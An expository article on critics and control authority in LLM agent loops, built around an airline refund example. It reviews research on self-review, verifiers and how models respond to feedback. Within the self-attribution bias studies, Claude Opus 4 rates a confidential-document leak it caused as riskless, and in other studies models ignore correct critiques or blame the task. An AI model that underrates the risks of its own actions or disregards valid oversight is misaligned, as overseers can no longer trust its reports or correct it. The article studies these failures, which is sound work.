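# Critics and control authority in LLM agent loops

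## How critics are wired into agent loops, and what control authority means

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent uses such a model for a task with many steps. At each step, the model reads a description of the situation and proposes an action, such as a database query. An ordinary program carries out the action and returns the result to the model as text. This cycle is the agent loop, and the full sequence of steps on one task is the agent's trajectory. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and search the web.

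Models make mistakes, and an early mistake can spoil every later step, so many developers add a component that looks for errors. The component whose output becomes the action is the actor. The component that judges the actor's plan, action or result is the critic. It may be a second model, a program such as a set of software tests, or the same model under a different instruction. (The two names come from reinforcement learning, where the critic helps to train the actor.)

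The harness, the ordinary program around the models, determines what a critique can do. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. The harness builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls the tools and keeps the loop going without a human. Some harnesses only show the critique to the actor, while others block actions that the critic has rejected. If the harness only shows the critique, an error the critic finds may go uncorrected. Blocking actions can disrupt work that was going well.

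### A refund that the rules forbid

The example here is an airline's customer-service agent dealing with an invented customer. The agent's rules come from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test in which a language model plays the customer and the agent has a booking database, tools and a written policy. The benchmark is still in use, though *J-tau* (2026) reports that some of its tasks remain unsolvable or lack a single right outcome. Customers can cancel within 24 hours of booking, if the airline cancelled the flight, or if they have a business ticket. Otherwise they need travel insurance that covers the reason, regardless of membership status.

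1. A gold member writes that her plans have changed and that she wants her money back for an economy booking. The harness puts her message, the policy and the list of tools into the actor's context, the text that the model reads before it answers.
2. The actor outputs a call to the lookup tool. The harness runs it and appends the result: economy class, booked three days ago, no insurance.
3. The actor lists the details of the cancellation and asks her to confirm. She writes "yes".
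4. The actor outputs a call to the cancellation tool.
5. The harness runs the call. The booking is gone, and the refund reaches her card within about a week.

The mistake happens at step 4 but has no effect until step 5. Suppose that between the two steps a critic reads the proposed call and correctly writes that the booking does not qualify. Nothing else in τ-bench would prevent the refund. The agent's policy includes the warning "The API does not check these for the agent", where the API is the interface through which the agent calls its tools. The benchmark's code does enforce some other rules. For example, the retail tool for exchanges returns an error if the order has not yet arrived, whatever the model outputs.

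*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) defines the context at step *t* as the history of observations and actions, c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), and the actor draws its next action from a probability distribution π(a_t | c_t). The model may also produce a "thought", which is text that lengthens the context without changing the outside world. A critique that the harness passes to the actor also only adds text to the context, whoever wrote it. It may shift the probabilities a great deal or hardly at all. Such a critique is advisory, meaning that it reaches the actor as text and the actor may ignore it. Uptake is the degree to which the actor's next output follows the critique.

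The τ-bench experiments give a rough idea of how much the effect of the same text can vary between models. Removing the airline policy from the prompt cut GPT-4o's success rate from 33.2 to 10.8 percent, but GPT-3.5's only from 10.8 to 9.6 percent. Both models are long out of date, and GPT-3.5 failed so often even with the policy that its success rate had little room to fall.

### Three designs from 2023

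The simplest wiring uses one model in every role. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, prompt a model for a draft, prompt it again for feedback on the draft, and prompt it a third time for a revision:

y_{t+1} = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y_0 ‖ fb_0 ‖ … ‖ y_t ‖ fb_t)

Here M is the model, p_refine is the instruction to revise, x is the task, each y is a draft, each fb is the feedback on that draft, and ‖ joins pieces of text. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or when the feedback contains a stop signal, and the harness normally returns the last draft. In the refund example, the first draft would be the cancellation call, and the feedback would be that the insurance is missing. The revision could still be the same call, and after the last round the harness would run it because it has no other instruction. For tasks in which a revision can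 improve one quality and damage another, such as inventing acronyms, Madaan and colleagues also have the model score each draft and use the scores to help select which one to return.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) keeps this loop but changes what goes into the critique. The model first checks its answer with a tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and the harness copies the result into the critique as external feedback, meaning information from outside the model. In the refund case, the critique would contain the booking date and the insurance field from the database, which makes the critique far harder to get wrong. The same model then writes the next version from the task, the old answer and the critique, but it can still ignore the database entry. For factual questions, the loop ends when the answer stays the same over two successive corrections, to save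 work, so an actor that ignores the critique twice gets its answer accepted.

*Reflexion*, by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), evaluates whole attempts at a task. An actor works through the task from start to finish, and an evaluator then scores the trajectory. Depending on the task, the evaluator is a comparison with the known answer, a hand-written rule or another call to a language model. If the score is bad, a third component writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the harness stores it in a memory that usually holds one to three such notes. The actor reads the memory at its next attempt. In one set of experiments, the tasks were household errands in a text game, and the hand-written rule triggered a reflection when the same action had brought the same response more than three times in a row or when the agent had taken more than 30 actions. The harness then reset the room and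 the actor began again.

A refund can't be reset this way, because the airline has already paid by the time the evaluator scores the attempt. Yao and colleagues left self-reflection out of their τ-bench experiments because a real agent gets only one chance to serve the customer. (Shinn is an author of both papers.) The design is still used where the agent can easily retry or where the evaluator runs more often. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) keeps the limit of three stored notes but has the evaluator score every action, so the agent can receive a reflection before the task ends.

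| Design | Source of the critique | What can change the output or action | What can end the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | The same model, under a feedback prompt | Only the revision call | A stop signal in the feedback; the round limit |
| CRITIC | The same model, with tool results | Only the correction call | A verdict of "correct"; an unchanged answer; the round limit |
| Reflexion | An evaluator's score and a written reflection | Only the actor, at its next attempt | The evaluator's verdict; a limit on attempts |

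### Control authority

Control authority is the power of a component to change what the agent does, whatever the other components prefer. To make this exact, let *a* be the actor's output, *k* the critic's, and *h* the rule by which the harness turns the two into the action that it really executes:

e = h(a, k)

With an advisory critique, *e* = *a*. The critique may have influenced the actor's choice of *a*, but once the actor has produced *a*, changing *k* would not change *e*. With a check in front of the tool, *e* = *a* if *k* is a pass, and otherwise the actor gets an error message. The critic has control authority over an action if, with *a* held fixed, some other value of *k* would have changed *e*. A binding verdict is a judgement that the harness enforces in this way, without the actor's consent.

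Under this definition, a critic's authority depends on how it is wired into the loop, not on how capable it is. Ten lines of code that compare a booking date with today's date can have authority, while the strongest model available lacks it if its comments are only added to another model's context.

Authority also varies by decision, and the designs in the table give the critic more of it when it approves an output than when it rejects one. A verdict of "correct" ends the loop and makes the current output final, so a mistaken approval of the refund stands. A verdict of "wrong" only triggers another attempt, and the actor alone decides what that attempt contains, even if the critic was right to object to the refund.

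### Monitoring without control

Psychologists distinguished monitoring from control long before language models existed. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) studied how people supervise their own learning and recall. They divided mental processes into an object level, which does the remembering, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object level. Monitoring passes information from the object level to the meta-level, while control lets the meta-level change the object level by starting, continuing or stopping an action. Control alone gives the meta-level no information about the object level, so a system also needs monitoring, which is logically separate.

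Monitoring can therefore exist without control. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike mechanism" that has information about a system but no control over it, and give the example of "a time traveller who isn't allowed to affect history". A critic whose comments go only into a log file is in this position. An advisory critic's text, by contrast, goes back to the actor. If the actor complies, the critic controls it in Nelson and Narens's sense, because the critique modified the action. The critic still has no control authority, because the effect depended on the actor's compliance.

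Control can also work perfectly and still rest on poor monitoring. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens report, people studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they later recalled 49 percent. They had full control over when to stop studying, and they stopped too early. An agent loop that ends when its critic approves the output can fail in the same way.

Several recent works apply the framework to LLMs, some more strictly than others. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) complain that authors often use "metacognition" for plain reflection and revision. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, stay closer to the original framework, arguing that models may carry signals about their own reliability and still fail to use them when choosing actions. They propose a layer above the loop, with a monitor that tracks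 progress and a controller that intervenes. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes a similar harness, which asks the model before an attempt whether it expects to solve the problem and passes such self-assessments to a learned rule that makes the decisions.

In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) tested 20 current models, asking them after each answer in five of six task groups whether to keep or withdraw it. Five models kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. Cacioli calls this consistent with monitoring without control, where a model detects its errors but doesn't act on them. It is also consistent with no monitoring, since the test records only the decision and a model with no inner signal of error would behave the same way. Eight other models withdrew wrong answers clearly more often than right ones. DeepSeek R1 withdrew over 90 percent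 of its answers, although it scored 100 percent for accuracy on four of the five groups. If those decisions had controlled an agent's actions, the agent would have discarded almost all of its good work.

### The arithmetic of repair

For a critique to repair an error, three things have to go right in sequence:

P(repair) = P(detected) × P(followed, given detected) × P(fixed, given followed)

This is the chain rule of probability, so the factors need not be independent. It covers a single round and leaves out errors that the actor would have corrected unprompted. The middle factor is the probability of uptake.

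Suppose, for illustration, that the critic detects 90 percent of errors, the actor follows 20 percent of the correct critiques, and 80 percent of the followed critiques lead to a proper fix. Then P(repair) = 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.144, so the loop repairs 144 of every 1,000 errors. A perfect critic would raise this to 1.0 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, or 160 errors. Keeping the original critic and raising uptake to 90 percent would give 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648, or 648 errors. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so a developer starting with 20 percent uptake would gain more by raising uptake than by improving the critic.

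Rounds are not independent, so adding more helps less than one might hope. If they were independent, four rounds with a 0.144 chance of repair each would give a total chance of 1 − 0.856⁴, about 0.46. The true figure is probably well below that, because an actor that disregarded the point about insurance in round one gets the same point in round two, quite possibly with its own earlier refusal in the context.

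### Six routes by which a critique can take effect

For the refund, the options look like this:

- Advice: the harness adds the critique to the actor's context, and the actor decides.
- Gate: the harness runs the cancellation only if the call passes a check first.
- Acceptance test: the harness does not count the case as finished until the result passes a check.
- Override: the harness drops the actor's call and runs the critic's choice, such as a transfer to a human employee.
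- Rollback: the harness undoes the cancellation, restores the booking and lets the actor try again.
- Training: developers use the critic's verdicts to adjust a model's weights, so that it proposes fewer forbidden refunds in future.

A gate sets the middle factor to 1 for the action it guards, because the actor's agreement no longer matters. The last factor then matters most. In τ-bench, the right outcome for this customer is an unchanged database, so blocking the cancellation is enough if the actor makes no other changes. But the agent also has a tool for sending travel certificates, which the policy reserves for complaints about cancelled or delayed flights, and a blocked actor could send one to console the customer.

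High uptake also doesn't distinguish good critiques from bad ones. Suppose the customer had booked 20 hours ago and the critic misread the date. An actor free to ignore the critique could have checked the booking again and cancelled it, as the rules allow. If the critic is a gate, its mistake blocks the cancellation, and the customer loses a refund that the airline owes her.

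## Why the critic may miss the error

The critic in the refund example noticed that the booking did not qualify. A real critic might well have approved the cancellation, because it often works from the same knowledge, text and evidence as the actor that made the mistake.

If the actor and critic are the same model with different instructions, and that model tends to treat gold members as exempt from the rules, it will tend to do so in both roles. If the critic reads the whole conversation, the actor's argument for the refund can sway its verdict. If the critic gets only the actor's summary, and the summary wrongly states that the customer has insurance, the critic can't tell that the database has no such record. A different model might not share the tendency to exempt gold members, and a fresh context removes the actor's argument, but only checking the database would reveal that the summary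 is false.

A detection rate means little on its own, since a critic that objects to everything detects every error. Let *w* be the share of the actor's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong outputs that the critic flags, and *f* the share of right outputs that it flags. Among the outputs that the critic approves, the share of wrong ones is:

P(wrong | approved) = w(1 − d) / [w(1 − d) + (1 − w)(1 − f)]

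With *w* = 0.2, *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, this comes to about 0.027, so approval cuts the error rate from 20 percent to under 3 percent. If *d* equals *f*, the result is *w*, so the critic's approval carries no information, however often it objects.

### A checklist that nearly always passed

The simplest critic is a checklist that the actor fills in as it works. *ReFlect* (Huang, 2026) tested one in a pilot of 360 runs with two models from 2024, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which each have about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The models worked on ten problems in each of six domains: software repair, questions about scientific papers, logic, competition mathematics, household planning and questions about financial tables. Each model tried every problem once by reasoning straight through to an answer, once with a ReAct loop and once with a ReAct loop plus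 the checklist. After every three steps, the model used the checklist to review its current state, look for contradictions and unsupported assumptions, judge its direction and decide whether to continue.

The checklist did not beat both of the other methods in any domain. In competition mathematics, neither model solved any problems with it, while each solved one or two without it. Ten problems are too few to show that the checklist did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

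Huang then audited 100 of Qwen's reflections. Ninety were formulaic statements that nothing was wrong and the work was on track, and only eight raised a real issue or led to a change of course. Some of the ninety may have been right. For example, all ten reflections on financial questions were formulaic, but the pilot's scoring of those questions looks faulty because direct answers scored 10 percent in the pilot and about 80 percent in the main experiment, after Huang revised the scoring. The formulaic reflections on mathematics, 14 out of 20, are harder to defend because Qwen got all ten problems wrong with the checklist.

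Reflection changed the answer in one of Qwen's 60 runs, from one wrong answer to another, and in none of Llama's 60. Llama's result is weak evidence about the quality of its reflections, because 85 percent of its checklist runs contained no proper reflection. Llama often wrote its own list instead of following the format, and in 23 percent of runs it repeated the same phrase until it ran out of space.

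The pilot is therefore mostly evidence of weak detection. With only eight substantive reflections, the actor had few critiques to use or ignore.

### Is the shared stream to blame?

Huang traces the failures to one design mistake, making the model "both thinker and auditor in the same generation stream". The pilot can't confirm this because it had no separate auditor for comparison. Huang's later experiments added separate steps to check the answers to 300 problems, using nine mechanisms that included a verbal review, running code and a set of formatting rules. In one variant, the checker was a different model, GPT-4o-mini, which saw only the problem and the answer.

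Huang reports false-approval rates between 76 and 98 percent for all nine. If the shared stream were the main cause, GPT-4o-mini should have done much better than a model reviewing its own answers. Its rates were 84 percent on Llama's answers and 90 percent on Qwen's, compared with 76 and 90 percent for the verbal review. Huang concludes that verification itself is the bottleneck, which fits poorly with the diagnosis from the pilot.

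These rates are hard to interpret, however. Average scores in the experiments were only about 20 percent, and Huang counts answers with partial credit as wrong. By the formula above, a check that approved everything would be mistaken in about 80 percent or more of its approvals. One of the nine checks had access to the correct answers, as an upper bound on what checking could achieve, and its rate was still 87 percent for both models. A check that used the correct answers properly would reject nearly every wrong answer, so either this check failed to use them or the figure measures something other than detection.

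A cleaner test keeps the model and the action fixed and changes only where the action appears. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write software patches and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. In the baseline, the model saw the patch in a user's message in a fresh context. In the other conditions, it rated the patch in the same reply that contained it, or in the next turn of the same conversation. The study used the repository's tests to check which patches worked.

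Khullar and colleagues measured detection by the chance that a model rates a working patch above a failing one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The figure was 0.99 when the model rated patches in a fresh context, 0.92 when it rated them in the turn after writing them, and 0.89 when it rated them in the same reply. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for failing patches. The drop occurred only when the model had written the patches itself. Placing another model's patches in the rater's earlier turn left the figure at 0.99. Telling the model that it had written a patch changed its average ratings of security risk by no more than about half a point out of ten.

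The shifts were larger when models acted through an email account. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 in the conversation where the leak had happened. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently help.

Huang's diagnosis is therefore partly right, since a shared conversation does weaken the critic. But the 0.99 result means that a model can judge its own patches very well without new evidence, at least on short tasks like these. Khullar and colleagues did not test the long trajectories on which agents usually go wrong.

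In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), reviewing in a fresh session did not help a model find more of the errors planted in its own work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, Song planted five errors in each, and the same model reviewed them. It found 27.1 percent of the planted errors in a fresh session and 28.3 percent in a single review in the original session. The fresh session produced fewer false alarms, but on a score that combines detection with false alarms the difference was not statistically significant. The fresh session had looked clearly better in the first of three runs, but Song withdrew that claim after checking the other runs and excluding one whose records might not have been genuine model output.

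Song found that a second review in the same session was worse than a review in a fresh one. The second review caught 22.7 percent of the planted errors, and only about a fifth of its objections matched one. Planted errors differ somewhat from a model's own mistakes, because the model may have got those points right in its original draft. Song's experiment is therefore better evidence of the effect of context than of shared gaps in knowledge.

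### A preference for its own work

Khullar and colleagues distinguish their effect from self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own output over an alternative. Self-preference can be harmless, because a strong model's output may be better, but it becomes a problem when the model's work is worse. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None of the models met Epoch's standard for its employees, so self-preference could still do harm on such work. The tasks, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe in *We tried to automate Epoch*, include graphic design and planning research projects. Such work often can't be checked by running a test, so a developer may have little besides a model's opinion to go on.

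One explanation for self-preference, which Khullar and colleagues take from Wataoka and colleagues, is that models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them. A model's own output is predictable to it almost by definition. If that is right, a fresh context would not remove the preference, because the predictability comes from the model's weights and not from the conversation. A critic from the same model family may not be independent enough either, since Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that models also favour the output of other models in their family.

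In an agent loop, such a critic would tend to approve the first draft and undervalue outside corrections. If the harness lets it choose between the actor's plan and a better one from a human, it may choose the actor's, even after reading both carefully.

### Finding an error and fixing it

A critic may also detect that an answer is wrong without being able to locate the mistake. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. In one solution, the model sorted "credulity", "phone" and "ponderosa" correctly but dropped "hypochlorite". Human annotators with no special training agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were. GPT-4, the best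 model at the time, identified the exact step, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, in 52.9 percent of cases.

More checks give a critic more chances to raise a false alarm. When Tyen and colleagues had models examine each step separately, the models found more of the real mistakes but also flagged more solutions that had no mistakes.

In the correction test, the harness cut off PaLM 2's solution just before the mistaken step, had the model regenerate that step until it changed (up to eight times), and let it continue from there. The model received no information about what was wrong. This fixed between 18 and 44 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with between 5 and 22 percent when restarting from a random step. Knowing the location clearly helped, but the "can correct" in the title somewhat overstates the result because most wrong answers stayed wrong.

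The procedure also turned some right answers into wrong ones. On a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, Tyen and colleagues calculate that it would raise the accuracy of a model that starts at 50 percent to 68.6 percent, but lower that of a model that starts at 99 percent to 92.8 percent. The fall is estimated from a small sample, in which three of 45 right answers became wrong. A drop still makes sense, because a model that is nearly always right has little to gain from redoing its work.

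Earlier in 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues had shown that models often fail to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, which Tyen and colleagues attributed to poor error detection. The ReFlect experiments suggest that correction is a bottleneck too. When a check flagged an answer and the model tried again, the new answer was correct in only 11 to 16 percent of cases, excluding two results based on nine cases each. The problems were harder than word sorting, and a flag did not give the model a verified location to restart from.

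More recent models can often tell which of their answers are wrong, but this ability doesn't simply rise with accuracy. In Cacioli's test, where models could withdraw their answers, GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy but ninth for withdrawing wrong answers more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked 13th for accuracy and second for selective withdrawal. A developer who picks the strongest actor as critic may therefore overlook a better one. The test also included six trick questions, and 17 of the 20 models got all of them wrong. All 17 kept their answers and bet that they were correct, so a second opinion from any of these models would have been useless on those questions.

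### Adding facts or adding opinions

Huang's remedy is to move the checking out of the model and into ordinary code. In the main version of ReFlect, a program sorts each problem by its features and sends it to one of seven tools. For mathematics, the model writes three short programs, the harness runs them, and the most common result becomes the answer. For software repair, if a patch is in the wrong format, the harness issues a binding rejection and has the model try again.

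Huang compared this with the 2023 designs on 300 problems, using the same two models as in the pilot. The scores below are averages over both models. The first scoring covers a single run. The revised scoring, which marks financial questions differently, averages three runs for every method except full ReFlect. Tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, are a rough measure of cost.

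| Method | First scoring (%) | Revised scoring (%) | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15.0 | 26.9 | 2,001 |
| ReAct | 14.2 | 26.5 | 4,087 |
| Self-Refine, three rounds | 13.4 | 27.2 | 8,361 |
| Reflexion, three attempts | 19.2 | 27.8 | 32,062 |
| Code for mathematics and finance | 28.0 | 29.3 | 9,194 |
| Full ReFlect | not given | 48.8 | 1,993 |

Running code for mathematics and finance beat answering directly by 13 points under the first scoring but by 2.4 points under the revised scoring, so most of the apparent gain probably came from how Huang marked the financial questions. Self-Refine and Reflexion gained less than a point over a direct answer, while using four and sixteen times as many tokens, respectively.

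The jump to 48.8 percent comes from two more tools that Huang built for particular tasks. One forces software patches into a valid format and accounts for about 14 of the roughly 20 extra points. Huang scored the patches on format and never ran the tests, so the scores don't show how many patches fix the bug. The other tool is a 212-line program that tracks the state of a household and checks whether each planned action is possible, such as whether the agent is holding the object it wants to put down. It raised Llama's score on household planning from under 1 percent to 34 percent, and Qwen's from 1 percent to 39 percent. This gain is more convincing because the program keeps track of the household's state, which the models do badly.

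The code also made some results worse. On average across six models, full ReFlect solved 25.1 percent of the problems that the model had got wrong when answering directly, but failed 7.5 percent of those the model had got right. Qwen's score in logic fell from 78 to 68 percent.

A tool helps most when it supplies a fact that the actor did not have, such as a test result or a database entry. Another model, with different training, helps if its errors differ from the actor's, but it may have to judge from the same incomplete account. Asking the same model again adds neither new facts nor different training. Running code doesn't always add information either, because a program that the actor wrote from a mistaken reading of the problem can run correctly and still give the wrong answer. Huang's code-based method gave the same wrong answer in all three runs on about 25 to 31 percent of the problems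 it got wrong, compared with about 21 percent for direct answers.

### Knowing what a check can settle

Someone still has to decide which rules a program can check and which need judgement. In the refund policy, a program can check whether the customer booked within the last 24 hours, but deciding whether her insurance covers a change of plans may take interpretation. If a model sorts the rules, it can assign one that needs judgement to a program that will approve anything with the right fields filled in.

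Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models to sort 832 such conditions, drawn from sources that included the EU's AI Act, guidance from a US financial regulator and the rules of a working credit agent. The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases. They often disagreed on regulations, and in opposite directions, but on the credit agent's rules they all tended to claim wrongly that a program would be enough. GPT-4o made this mistake on 1 percent of the regulatory conditions that needed judgement and on 71 percent of the agent's. The second figure rests on only 24 conditions, and it is pushed up because Rhodes counted conditions that need both a program and a judge as matters of judgement. All four models showed the shift in direction.

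A panel of models is a safeguard only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. When all four models agreed that a program could settle a condition, they were right 97 percent of the time on regulations and 83 percent on the agent's rules, where 67 percent of the conditions were suitable for a program anyway. Rhodes also tried accepting a program if its verdicts matched those of a model acting as judge. This selected programs that reproduced the judge's opinions, whether or not a program could settle the condition. Having a model read the evidence five times and looking for inconsistency did no better than chance, because the model usually made the same judgement every time.

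The credit agent's rules also show how a check can rely on the actor's own account. One rule forbids the agent from setting a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. A program can read that field, but the agent fills it in, so the check would only confirm what the agent had claimed. Rhodes therefore admits a program only if it reads fields that the agent cannot write, changes its verdict when the relevant facts change, and gives the same verdict when the record is reworded. This test rejected five of the seven conditions that the panel had wrongly passed, but it let through some mistakes of its own, so its accuracy was 85 percent, only slightly higher than the panel's. It replaced 27 percent of the calls to a judge, while the panel would have replaced 56 percent.

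Even a program that passes these tests may cover only part of a rule. Rhodes found one program that checked only one of its rule's three obligations. In the refund case, a program that reads the insurance field straight from the airline's database would catch the gold member's missing insurance every time. But it would also approve a refund for an insured customer even if the insurance didn't cover their reason for cancelling.

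## Why the actor may not follow a correct critique

Even a critic that always notices the gold member's missing insurance may fail to stop her refund if the harness only passes the finding to the actor. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An advisory critique reaches the actor only as text in its context.
2. Only the actor's output becomes an action.
3. The critique can therefore change what happens only by changing what the actor outputs.

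This puts a ceiling on what a critique can achieve. Let *c* be the actor's context, *k* the critique, and *R* the set of actions that would be right at this step. The critique changes the chance of a right action by

Δ = π(R | c ‖ k) − π(R | c)

and Δ can't be larger than the biggest change that the critique makes to the probability of any set of actions *S*:

|Δ| ≤ max_S |π(S | c ‖ k) − π(S | c)|

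The right-hand side, which statisticians call the total variation distance, depends only on how the actor responds to the text. Suppose the actor would cancel the booking with probability 0.90, and the critique lowers this to 0.85. The critique then prevents five wrongful refunds in a hundred such cases. A critic with better evidence would prevent more only if its text lowered the probability further.

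Advice can still be useful, because a critic may have a large effect on an actor it doesn't control. In experiments, language models' responses to critiques have ranged from no change at all to far too much.

### When advice works

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in answers to 500 hard questions. One type of error removed a crucial detail, such as the condition that limits a database command to inactive accounts. Models then revised the flawed answers with or without a simulated user's comment. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6 percent of the errors with the comment and 86.3 percent without it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed 77.9 percent with the comment and 42.7 percent without it. The comment probably helped Qwen3-8B more because it found fewer of the errors by itself.

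Comments from real conversations also raised the rates, from 70 to 89 percent for Gemini and from 26 to 53 percent for Qwen, though the automatic scoring agreed only weakly with human annotators on this part of the data.

A correct critique can be wasted even after the actor follows it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. On the real conversations, it chose the corrected version in 34 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54 percent of Qwen's. A harness that lets a model pick the best draft could therefore discard the correction.

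The content of a critique strongly affects how much the actor repairs. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models retry failed tasks up to four times, with feedback after each failure. On tasks that require specialised knowledge, actors repaired 73.8 percent of the requirements that their first attempts had failed when the critiques came from a model that could see the grading rubric. When the critiques came from a model that couldn't see the rubric, actors repaired 36.8 percent, almost the same as the 36.5 percent they repaired when they tried again with no feedback and no memory of their first answer.

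Outside feedback isn't always needed, even where it helps. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), feedback from a larger model raised Mistral-7B's share of unbiased answers about age from 58.6 to 98.8 percent. With no critic, an instruction to avoid stereotypes and reason step by step raised it to 99.3 percent.

### Errors that survive near-perfect feedback

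In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the critic almost every advantage. The critic, GPT-4.1 mini, had the correct answer and, for some of the nine tasks, a full solution. It explained what was wrong, and a filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the explanation. The solver then tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier answers and the feedback in its context. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

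Jiang and colleagues found that solvers' scores rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the score they would reach if they used all the good feedback they received. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, even the best solvers ended 15 to 25 percent below that ceiling. On graduate-level science questions, the gap was 3 to 8 percent.

On multiple-choice questions, the solvers often kept returning to one or two options after feedback that these were wrong. Some of the questions had only four options, so a solver that crossed off each rejected answer would have been right by its fourth attempt.

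Jiang and colleagues then used another model, o4-mini, to classify the problems that Claude 3.7 still had wrong after ten rounds. Depending on the test and the version of Claude, o4-mini attributed between 62.8 and 100 percent of them to what they call feedback resistance, the solver's failure to incorporate clear and accurate feedback. It attributed most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96 percent of the labels they checked.

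These figures are shares of the errors that remained after ten rounds. The earlier rounds had already removed the errors that feedback fixes easily, so the figures don't mean that Claude ignored most of the feedback it received. The 100 percent for AIME also covers few problems, since the test has only 30.

"Resistance" also covers both solvers that repeat their old answer instead of following the critique and solvers that redo the faulty step but get it wrong again. On one task, multiplication under made-up rules based on hexadecimal numbers, no solver got above 20 percent even after ten rounds. Inability to do the task seems a more likely explanation for that result than failure to follow the critique.

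Neither the solver's confidence, its familiarity with the subject, nor the number of reasoning steps predicted which errors would persist, so the cause remains mostly unknown. Different solvers got stuck on different questions, so passing a stuck problem to another solver may be more useful than giving the same one another round.

Making the solver's output more random barely helped. It worked better to have the harness draw 25 answers, discard any the solver had already given, and pick one of the rest at random. This takes part of the decision away from the solver, which can't repeat a rejected answer if at least one of the 25 is new. Scores stayed below the ceiling because avoiding old wrong answers doesn't guarantee finding the right one.

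### Following the critique and failing anyway

Yen and colleagues tested newer models and looked more closely at what the actor did with each critique. They had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 revised attempts with the feedback that preceded them, on tasks in coding, following instructions and specialised knowledge. The actor satisfied none of the valid requests in 22 percent of the revisions, at least one in full or in part but not all in 34 percent, and all of them in 44 percent. Claude Sonnet independently labelled a sample and agreed in 80 percent of cases, though less often on the specialised tasks.

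On the coding tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same code in 48 percent of its attempts at revision and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 6 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

Others changed the wrong part of their response. In one task, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs that was supposed to decline off-topic questions. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and GPT-5.2 answered. The feedback pointed out that it should have declined, but it kept answering in all five attempts and changed only the side job it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits to commissions.

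An actor can also understand a critique without acting on it. In one coding task, the tests called a function whose name was missing from the instructions but shown in the feedback. Qwen3 Coder Flash submitted the same code three times. On its fourth attempt, it wrote that the names didn't match, attributed the mismatch to a copying error in the task, and kept the old name. Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function on the second attempt and passed.

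Many of the revisions that satisfied every request in the critique still failed, because the actor broke something that had been right while fixing something else. This was common when an answer had to meet many requirements at once, such as a podcast review with 18 requirements, and less common in coding. A critique that lists only faults does not identify the parts to leave alone. Listing those too might help, but Yen and colleagues did not test this.

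Because actors differ so much in how well they use feedback, developers can easily raise uptake by choosing an actor that uses it well. Ordinary benchmark scores are a poor guide to which actors do. Across 26 pairs of models and benchmarks, a model's gain from extra independent attempts had almost no correlation (−0.08) with its gain from feedback.

Yen and colleagues simulated choosing among four actors based on a trial of ten coding tasks. When they picked the actor that did best over five independent attempts, it went on to solve 70.8 percent of new tasks with feedback, compared with 96.8 percent when they picked the one that did best over three attempts with feedback. On an easier set of coding tasks, the gain was about eight percentage points.

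### Signals that an agent learned to ignore

Agents without a language model can also fail to use a signal. *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (Xie, 2026) studied small networks, each with roughly 37,000 parameters, that learn by trial and error to find food and avoid predators in a simulated world. Xie added three monitoring modules to each agent. One estimated the agent's confidence and surprise, another predicted its future internal states, and the third produced a sense of elapsed time. The agent received their outputs as extra inputs, much as an actor receives an advisory critique.

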